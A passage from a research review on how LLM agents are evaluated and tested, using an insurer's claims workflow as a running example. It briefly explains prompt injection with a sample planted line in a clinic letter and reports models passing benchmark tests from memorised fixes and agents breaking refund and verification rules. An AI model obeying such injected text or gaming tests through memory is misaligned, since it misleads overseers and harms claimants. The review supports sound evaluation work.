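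However, the stronger model was more consistent in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, a 2026 study of agents that diagnose the causes of faults. The study ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. Luna succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 32–36% of cases, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher with Sol, so its main advantage was that it repeated its successes. But three runs will usually miss rare failures. An agent that fails 5% of the time on a case will still pass all three runs 86% of the time.

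These results conflict less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency measure to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to always passing it scores no higher. The score also falls when an agent reaches the same correct answer by different routes or at different cost. An insurer that mainly wants the right decision every time would learn more from pass^k, which rises when consistent failures become consistent successes.

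Consistency alone doesn't show that an agent works well, since agents can also fail the same way every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, counts an attempt as correct only if every decision in it is correct. On one of its three types of task, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents, and the best agent reached only 11%. If the insurer's agent always reads "since early March" as six completed weeks, 20 runs of the same file will agree with one another, but that agreement won't show whether the agent read the date correctly.

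Repeated runs can also show where behaviour diverges. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on the choice and order of tools averaged 0.87, while agreement on the arguments (the values passed to those tools) averaged 0.69. The insurer's agent might search the file before writing to the clinic in every run, but search for "physiotherapy" in one and "conservative treatment" in another, and so find different pages. On different tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found more variation in the order of actions than in the choice of actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) argues that benchmarks for clinical agents should rerun each case and compare the order of actions as well as the verdict.

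Many researchers still don't repeat their runs. Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, looked at a small, informally selected sample of 18 papers on agents from leading software engineering conferences. Most had not examined how random variation or model settings affected their results. A single run can be misleading. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* ran the coding agent Codex with Luna three times and got success rates of 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread wide enough to reverse many comparisons between methods.

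### What happens as tasks get longer

Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which agents succeed half the time. Microsoft cites METR's estimate that this length has grown from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026, doubling about every seven months. So a workflow's length alone is no reason to think an agent can't complete it.

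A 50% success rate is a low standard for an insurer, though. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, one that completed 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 2.4 hours 90% of the time and 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. Real failure rates aren't constant, so this is only a rough guide to how much the required standard matters. Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than in proportion to task complexity, which depended on both the task's duration and its subject.

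The most detailed experiment on long chains of work is in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 models on real files from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking a complex edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which an expert would have to write. The experiment avoids this with a form of metamorphic testing that pairs every edit with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into a file for each category of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged file matches the original.

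Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each kind of document to compare its content before and after editing. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the similarity score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers chained ten round trips, making 20 edits in all. The scores below are the percentage similarity to the original document.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
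|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed the difference.

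Losses grew with length, but more slowly than if every round trip had lost the same share of the content. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% each time, it would have ended with 56% instead of 71.5%. This is partly because, as in the pass^8 example, an average over easy and hard documents falls more slowly than its starting value suggests. Python code, for instance, survived almost intact with 17 of the 19 models.

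The damage was also uneven within each chain. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, while many others did almost no harm. After the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had suffered such a drop, and by the end 38% had. Anyone who spot-checked the early edits would usually have found nothing wrong. The weaker models mostly deleted material, whereas the stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice.

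Three further comparisons used GPT 5.4. Lengthening the document from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens lowered the score after 20 edits from 91.4 to 59.9. Removing irrelevant documents from the prompt raised the score from 71.5 to 77.8, while giving the model tools to read and write files and run code lowered it to 68.3. The model often rewrote whole files even when it could have used code to change only the parts that needed editing.

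*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, describes the experiment as a stress test. The harness was simple, nobody checked the work between edits, and the score measured whether content survived rather than whether the user got what they wanted. Production systems can add verification steps. The models are no newer than March 2026, and progress has been fast. The version of GPT 4o in the experiment, 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7 after 20 edits. The exact losses may therefore be out of date. The finding that damage is sudden and scattered is more useful to the insurer, because it gives another reason to check the step 7 summary before the judgement at step 9.

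### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers the best evidence on whether work that passes tests is acceptable, because projects already have both automatic tests and people who decide what to accept. The main benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified, which, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, contains 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem and leaves other functions working.

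METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches written by AI agents for 95 of the benchmark's problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

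After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The average acceptance rate across the models was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, despite passing every test. Counting patches as accepted if they were at least 80% of the way there gave a similar result, so requests for small final corrections don't fully explain the gap.

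METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their code after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The figure of one half may not hold for other agents, since the four maintainers covered only three projects and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. But the conclusion that tests omit much of what a maintainer cares about doesn't depend on the exact figure.

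Security is one of the things tests omit. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on Python tasks that involved known security weaknesses. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 patches that passed the available functional checks but were still insecure. In one task, a program built a command from user input and executed it, so an attacker could make it run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the attack still worked. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on tasks chosen for their security problems, so the 17% rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the same tests would still miss this flaw if a stronger model left it in.

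One response is to write the maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. Criteria written in advance can include only the objections their writers thought of, so they narrow but do not close the requirement gap that Krentsel and colleagues describe.

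### Tests that fail correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

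In one case, users of a tool that draws diagrams of Python code wanted it to read type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer had created but the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed at once. In another case, the original patch fixed three faults in a mathematical function and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

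The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, which are the most likely to be faulty. If every other problem were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. That is still higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%, though Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR found only one problem out of 27 where the tests failed a patch that maintainers would accept. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 19%, so METR's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

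Some agents pass even these faulty tests. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had added this parameter. The pass is evidence of what the model remembered, and we can't infer much from it about how the model would fix a fault that nobody has fixed before.

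OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in another, with five engineers checking each task. Some tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged such weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

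By then the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all the tasks are broken ones that a model passed anyway. We can't tell from the score alone whether those passes came from lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. An insurer with its own test files should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Developers naturally investigate a failed test, and may change a sound agent to satisfy a bad test, but they have no reason to investigate a wrong pass because it looks like a success.

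### Grading the steps as well as the result

Li and colleagues designed their tasks to accept any route to the right result. This avoids penalising unexpected but sensible approaches, but it also fails to detect bad work that produces the right answer.

Rabanser and colleagues also examined the agents' steps. In the customer-service tasks, an LLM judge read whole traces for breaches of four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge or refund the correct amount, verify the customer's identity, and follow company policy even when a customer argues against it. Wrong amounts were the most common breach. The newest models broke the rules least often, and serious breaches were rare.

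This is encouraging, but it rests on 26 tasks and on another language model's judgement. The main results also report rule breaches and task success separately, so they don't show what share of successful runs broke a rule, which is the number a manager would most want. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and breaks a rule in 6%, the breaches could all be in failed runs or all in successful ones. Process checks add the least if they are all in failed runs, because an outcome check already catches those, and the most if they are all in successful runs.

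### From a benchmark to one insurer

An agent's score on one kind of office work doesn't reliably predict its score even on a similar kind. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance, with the same harness and style of grading. On average across 14 models, retail was the easiest of the five fields and car insurance the hardest. Even the car-insurance score would be a poor predictor of how well the health insurer's agent handles medical records.

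An agent's score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an agent handles 95% of typed letters correctly and 60% of handwritten ones. On a benchmark with 10% handwritten letters, it scores 91.5%. At an insurer where 40% of letters are handwritten, the same agent gets 81% right. The wording of instructions can also affect results. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did noticeably worse when someone rephrased a task without changing its meaning.

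Benchmarks also leave out the cases where the insurer most needs help. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose goals were ambiguous or whose outcomes a program couldn't verify, and their simulated customers cooperate and never change their minds. These choices are sensible for comparing models fairly, but a high score doesn't show how an agent would cope with a clinic that sends half the documents, contradicts itself on the telephone and then withdraws the request.

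The insurer can get closer by running the agent several times on its own past files and reporting results by type of file. This costs money each time the model or prompt changes, but running only a subset of the tasks can reduce the bill. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways to choose a subset on ten benchmarks. In one example, running 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, picked to cover different categories, cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 points.

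In one experiment, an LLM judge picked the tasks it rated hardest, and 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of a random sample. Testing only on hard tasks gives a misleadingly low success rate, so a team that wants both a fair estimate and failures to study needs two sets of tasks, a random one for the estimate and a hard one for finding failures.

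## Code and survey studies: how developers test and check their agents

The insurer could run its agent repeatedly on past files and compare each new version with the last, but few developers seem to do this. The evidence comes from the tests in open-source projects, which anyone can read, and from surveys and interviews, which also cover companies that keep their code private.

### Which parts the tests cover

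In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected tests from 39 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and 439 applications built with them. The projects contained about 127,000 test functions, each a short program that checks one thing. The researchers sampled 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and manually identified what each one tested.

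Most of the tests checked ordinary code. Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources accounted for 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. In each group, about 5% of the tests checked the model and about 1% checked prompts. In older machine-learning software, 24–30% of testing effort goes into the model. An insurer that tested its workflow as the agent developers did would have many tests for steps 1 to 6, and almost none that would fail if someone accidentally deleted a sentence from the instructions for step 9.

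Developers mostly adapted familiar techniques. More than a quarter of the tests ran the same check on several inputs, about three times the share in ordinary software. Some only checked that the output contained a particular item, which allows the wording around it to vary. DeepEval, a tool that has an LLM judge score the output, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests. Hasan and colleagues found no metamorphic tests and no systematic way to combine verdicts from repeated runs, so developers of open-source agents had hardly used these methods by mid-2025.

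Hasan and colleagues suggest that this is because developers test what they can control and observe, and because many accept a model's variability as a property of the system rather than a fault to look for. LLM judges can also be wrong, and using one of the most expensive models costs nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. Another reason, according to Huo and colleagues, is that general testing tools such as PyTest have no built-in checks for an agent's sequence of actions, for outputs that vary, or for work that one agent hands to another.

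The 1% figure for prompts is imprecise because it represents only about four tests in each sample. The true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%. Each project contributed to the sample in proportion to its number of tests, and ten projects held about 70% of all the application tests, so the application figures mainly describe those ten. The study also covered only Python files with conventional test names, which leaves out evals that developers keep in separate scripts. An eval that runs the whole agent exercises the prompt too, even if it is meant to test something else. Developers may therefore check prompts in ways that the 1% figure doesn't count.

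The researchers found 1,144 applications with at least two contributors and regular updates. Only 439 of them (38%) had more than one test file, which gives a rough idea of how many projects have hardly any tests.

Tests are more common in popular projects. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 agent projects that each had at least 100 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. A project counts in every row that applies to it.

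| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands cleans up old sandboxes correctly |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use refuses to open prohibited sites |
| Evals, benchmarks and red-team-like tests | 78 (49.7%) | Gemini CLI's agent chooses the expected tools |
| Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) | oh-my-claudecode rejects file paths that contain control characters |

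In red-teaming, testers attack the agent to find its weaknesses. One such attack is prompt injection, which puts instructions for the model to follow in text the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. For example, a clinic's letter might include the line "the insurer has already approved this request". Dai and colleagues found no test for prompt injection in 97.8% of the projects they consider exposed to it.

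The two studies count different things, which helps explain why half of these projects have evals or something similar when only about 1% of tests use an LLM judge. A project with one eval and 1,000 unit tests counts fully in the 49.7%, but it would add almost nothing to a share of test functions. Dai and colleagues also looked at more kinds of files than the other study, about a year later. They stress that their counts show that a test or safeguard exists, not that it works. Their reviewers checked the results of automated searches by hand, but didn't measure how often they agreed with one another.

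### How many faults the tests would catch

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is at finding faults. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

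Suppose the insurer's coverage lookup is correct, and one mutant leaves out the policy's last day, 30 June. The tests for 1 June and 1 July run every line but don't kill this mutant. A test for 30 June would kill it. Even a very good suite may score below 100%, because some mutants behave exactly like the original.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, applied this method to ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on the harness code that depends on the model's output, directly or through other code. This code reads the model's reply, runs the requested tool, updates the agent's memory and determines what happens after an error. In the insurer's workflow, it would include the code that receives the agent's request to write to the clinic and then pauses the run. On average, such code made up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches, since much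 of it makes decisions.

The projects' own tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code, and their average mutation score was 33.6%. For about 38% of the mutants, no test ran the faulty code. For another 26%, tests ran it but still passed. So when tests ran the faulty code, they caught the fault only a little more than half the time.

The researchers also examined 700 decision points in this code. Tests had tried every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool requests, but for only 18% of those that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work. The recovery figure is based on just 51 decision points, but the gap is still worrying because recovery matters so much in long runs.

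One of the ten agents, Kimi Code, did much better, with tests that ran 93% of the lines that depend on model output and killed 71% of the mutants. Like the other projects, it replaces the model with mocks, but its developers also built reusable parts: fake models that return valid replies for different situations, scripted exchanges, and local servers that imitate outside services. With these, a developer can recreate the middle of a long run in a test without building everything from scratch. The tests of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also use many mocks, but these are less organised, and the tests killed 53% of the mutants.

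### Untestable or merely untested

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a small language model, GPT-5-mini, to write tests for code that the existing tests miss. A made-up model reply is useful in a test only if the rest of the harness would accept it. HarnessTester therefore tells GPT-5-mini to follow the rules that connect the harness's parts, such as that every tool result must match an earlier tool request, and lets it look up the definitions it needs.

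HarnessTester targeted 100 functions in the latest version of each codebase and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the 88, and another 11 were in Roo Code, which had closed its public repository to new reports. Running the generator cost about $82 in total, though people also had to inspect every failed test.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before it saves a record of its actions, it replaces passwords and similar secrets with placeholders. The code did this for text and simple lists, but not for nested lists. The generated test put a fake credential in a nested list and saved the record, which still contained the credential. This bug doesn't involve the model's judgement, and a test for it gives the same result every time.

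Part of what seems untestable in agents can therefore be tested, but developers haven't done so. The insurer can't list every letter a clinic might send, but it can list the forms a model's reply may take and test how the harness handles each. These forms include replies with a missing field or a request for a tool that doesn't exist. The judgement at step 9 remains as hard to test.

Even for harness code, generated tests catch only some of the faults. In a separate trial, Xiong and colleagues used 250 previously fixed bugs that the projects' tests had missed at the time. They pointed HarnessTester to the function or class containing each bug, but it still exposed only 43 of them (17%), compared with two for the best existing generators.

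The study also allows a rough check of whether better-tested agents have fewer bugs. The coverage and mutation scores here are for the code that depends on model output.

| Agent | Lines that tests run | Mutation score | Bugs HarnessTester found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% | 5 |
| Roo Code | 68% | 61% | 11 |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% | 15 |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% | 18, in two codebases |
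| Aider | 54% | 35% | 13 |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 23 |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 24% | 7 |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 17% | 7 |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% | 16 |

Kimi Code has the best tests and the fewest bugs. But SWE-agent, PR-Agent and GPT Researcher score poorly for their tests and have only seven bugs each. They are also much smaller, with 13,000 to 31,000 lines of code compared with Kimi Code's 166,000. Ten projects that differ this much in size aren't enough to show whether better tests led to fewer bugs.

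### What teams report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked teams whether a person reads an agent's work before it takes effect, which a public repository doesn't show. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about deployed systems (those in production or in a pilot phase). Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

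Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% had agents that take fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used LLM judges, and 42% used fixed rules. Some used more than one method, and 39% combined an LLM judge with human checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

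The 74% figure shows how many respondents use human evaluation, not how many rely on it most, because respondents could choose several methods. The abstract by Pan and colleagues nevertheless says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The figure for interventions may also include cases other than review, such as when an assistant looks up an answer in three steps and then waits for the user's next question.

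One interviewed team runs a workflow much like the insurer's, but from the clinic's side. Its agent helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approvals, in a fixed sequence of coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification. An LLM judge scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

This team's experience also shows why benchmarks are scarce. Its field has no public data to build on, so making a test set took months of collecting and labelling. Other teams adapt their agent to each client's tools and ways of speaking, and would need a new benchmark every time. Feedback can also arrive late. A coding agent's work can be compiled and tested straight away, but the insurance team finds out about a mistake when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. By then the team may have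 changed the prompt several times, which makes the mistake harder to trace.

Without quick feedback, teams limit what their agents can do. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of the main tasks in advance. Some agents can only read data and write reports, and in one case engineers carry out the actions the agent recommends. The organisation's own employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, so mistakes do less harm and an expert is usually close by. One team keeps older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade can break a workflow.

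The sample is small and not random. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents at a Berkeley summit and a meetup, and through an online course, social media and professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, and company policy often determined who could take part. Even if the 31 people who answered about evaluation methods had been a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The researchers describe the study as a record of leading practice rather than a survey of the whole field.

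The answers are also more than a year old. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so the usual limit on steps may have risen. The 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* uses the same 2025 data. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 practitioners, which is too few to update the percentages, and most of them work on question answering, dialogue or summarising.

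### Where code and answers agree

Both kinds of study find that developers focus on what they can control most. The open-source projects mainly test tools and other ordinary code, and the interviewed teams mainly use fixed sequences of tasks. Many projects and teams have no prepared tests of the agent's own decisions. Half of the projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed had no evals or similar tests, and three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set. The agreement is more informative because the two groups built their agents differently. Hasan and colleagues chose applications that use an agent framework, whereas 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent code.

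Human approval also appears in both kinds of study, though less clearly in the code. Dai and colleagues found approval or authorisation controls in 143 (92%) of 156 projects whose agents can send data or trigger actions over a network. The category includes ordinary access checks, such as a secret token that a program must present, so a person probably approves actions in fewer projects than that. These controls were more common than security or safety tests, which suggests that some projects have the controls but no test that would fail if they stopped working.

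None of these studies compares outcomes. A count of tests or safeguards doesn't show how many failures they prevented. A high mutation score shows that a suite catches artificial faults, which may differ from the ones that hurt users. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production. In a summary for lay readers, they write that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but they didn't rank the agents by performance or study a comparable group that failed. Failed projects may have been just as simple and had just as much human review. Teams may also review closely because their agents are unreliable, in which case a survey could find more review where there are more failures, even if the review works.

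A better study would follow similar teams that use different methods and count the failures that reach users. Case studies by Kohl and colleagues suggest that tests with mocks and traces help developers find the cause of a failure faster, but the researchers acknowledge that a large quantitative comparison of development with and without such tests is still needed.

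## Collections of failures: are they architectural?

Several research groups have collected agent failures and sorted them by cause. Whether their counts support the claim that agent failures in production are often not architectural depends on what "architectural" means. In the narrow sense, a failure is architectural only if it comes from how the system's parts are arranged. In the broad sense, it can come from anything in the system around the model, including harness bugs, poor instructions and the lack of a fallback when an outside service breaks.

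### Five causes of one failed tool call

Suppose that at step 7 the insurer's agent asks a clinic's records system for the physiotherapist's notes and gets the reply "no such record". At least five things could have gone wrong.

| Source | What went wrong | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the parts | One agent found the patient's record number, but a second agent makes the request and never receives it | Keep the number where both agents can read it |
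| Harness bug | The harness drops the zero at the start of the number | Correct the code |
| Model's judgement | The agent has the right number but sends the policy number | Use a better model, or check the number before sending it |
| Unclear instructions or missing context | Nobody told the agent that this clinic files notes by date of birth | Add the rule to the instructions |
| Outside conditions | The clinic moved its records to a new system overnight | Update the connection |

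The error message is the same in every row, and the rows overlap. The agent's mix-up with the policy number would do no harm if the harness rejected any number of the wrong length, so one engineer might blame the model and another the harness.

### The Birmingham study

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, University of Birmingham, 2026) collects failures from GitHub and research papers. The researchers searched GitHub for issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes to code) that mentioned agentic systems and words such as "error", "timeout", "wrong tool" or "crash". About 7,000 search hits yielded 467 issues and pull requests with a usable failure. A language model split these into single faults, and the researchers checked the divisions by hand. This produced 1,196 failure episodes from 229 repositories, none of which supplied more than 8.9% of the episodes.

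The researchers attributed 618 episodes (51.7%) to avoidable behaviour by the agent, 568 (47.5%) to conditions outside it, and ten (0.8%) to a mixture. A second person independently labelled 150 of the episodes, and agreement on this question was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the split is nearly even, this means the two people disagreed on about one episode in seven. The four-point difference between the main shares is therefore too small to show which source is more common.

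The failures from GitHub look very different from the 397 extracted from papers. An API (first row) is the interface through which one program uses another.

| | GitHub episodes | Records from papers |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Misuse of a tool by the agent | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Misinterpretation of what the agent perceived | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Planning failure | 0.7% | 8.1% |
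| Any failure located in the execution stage | 77.3% | 30.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the GitHub episodes (771 of the 1,189 with complete labels) occurred while the agent was carrying out an action. Of these, 61% came from outside conditions and 39% from the agent, so developers can infer little about the cause from a failed action alone. Li, Bahsoon and Chen also inspected 50 episodes and found a visible repair for 17. Developers had repaired all ten non-agent failures outside the agent. They had repaired four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself, and the other three by changing configuration, framework code or documentation. Seventeen repairs are too few for percentages, but they suggest that separating agent failures from non-agent failures helps developers find where to make the repair.

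The study doesn't measure architecture directly. It counts an agent that keeps retrying a failed call as an agent failure, although one remedy the researchers list is a retry limit, which is harness code. It counts wrongly formatted input as a non-agent failure, whether a user or another part of the system produced it. A failure caused by a bad arrangement of parts could therefore fall in either category, so neither 51.7% nor 47.5% is an estimate of the share of failures that are architectural.

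The method also favours failures that leave an error message. Someone whose tool call crashes can paste the error into a bug report, and it will probably contain one of the search words, but someone whose agent chose a poor strategy may never notice. The rule for locating failures has a similar effect. Annotators assigned a failure to the stage where it began if the evidence showed this, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. A bad plan that first shows up as a failed call, with no record of the plan, therefore counts as an execution failure.

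Li, Bahsoon and Chen therefore describe their results as differences in what each source makes visible, not as rates of failure in real use. When they kept only the 22 papers that were empirical studies of language-model agents, the gap in the share of execution failures was still 47 percentage points. The GitHub searches ended between May and August 2025, so the proportions may have changed as agents improved. The researchers later tried their categories on papers published up to September 2026, and 68 of 69 new failures fitted, which supports the categories.

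Benchmarks show almost the opposite. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 47% of the failures that the researchers could classify came from a bad approach (30% from a wrong strategy and 17% from giving up too early). Only 22% were execution errors, such as output in the wrong format. These figures leave out timeouts and exhausted resources, and the tools in a benchmark normally work. Researchers can also read the whole trace of a failed run, whereas a bug report may contain only its last few lines. Both counts can therefore be accurate even if bad plans are rare in bug reports and common in benchmark traces.

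Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, manually analysed 243 failed attempts out of 900 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. They suggest that models may be good at finding the faulty code, which has traditionally been one of the hardest parts of automatic repair. But the attempts were on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found that some of that benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, so failures collected from it may include some good work.

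### Bugs in frameworks and agents

Repairs come closer to measuring architecture, because they show what developers had to change. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) covers 409 fixed bugs in five agent frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. Ordinary programming mistakes, such as an unhandled case, caused 51.8% of them. Faults specific to agents caused 21.5%, documentation 12.5%, and dependencies or the computing environment 11.5%. Users' mistakes caused the rest.

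Orchestration faults, in which the framework coordinates the workflow wrongly, caused only 16 of the 409 bugs (3.9%). In one, AutoGen mishandled a workflow that contained a loop, so no agent started and the run ended early. But 82 bugs (20%) were in the orchestration layer, the code that defines agents and the connections between them. The share of orchestration bugs is therefore about 4% when counted by cause and 20% when counted by location. The count by location would include a misspelt variable in that layer, which can be corrected without changing how the system's parts are arranged.

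*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 repositories and tabulated root causes for 361. The most common cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data format, where one part passes on something the next can't read. Dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and the agent's code no longer works with it, was second at 21.9%. The paper attributed only 2.8% to "architectural coupling", as when CrewAI changed how it creates its agent classes and components that relied on the old method stopped working.

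A further 14.1% came from "state management complexity". This partly fits the narrow meaning of architecture, because it concerns where the system keeps information. In one case, different steps of the agent Letta stored its state with different fields, and later steps crashed when they looked for a missing one. That could equally be a plain coding mistake. Adding the whole category to the 2.8% gives about 17%, which is a generous figure for this sample.

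In Shah and colleagues' data, unstable external APIs (3.3%), changes to the interfaces of language models (11.6%) and changes to outside libraries together account for about 37% of faults. The 3.3% alone seems to contradict the Birmingham study on outside conditions, but it covers only one of these three categories. It may also be an undercount, because the sample consists of closed issues and merged code changes, and an outage that ends by itself may leave nothing to merge.

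Neither study can show how often the model's judgement is at fault. Zhang, Zhang and Tan excluded cases in which the code works as intended but the agent still fails its task. Shah and colleagues selected faults that developers had handled in Python code or documentation, and 234 of their 385 came from frameworks, compared with 37 from finished applications. Of the 145 practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% said the categories covered the faults they had met. Some of the others asked for categories for errors of meaning and poor coordination between agents, faults that are hard to find in code repairs.

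### Failures that belong to a pairing

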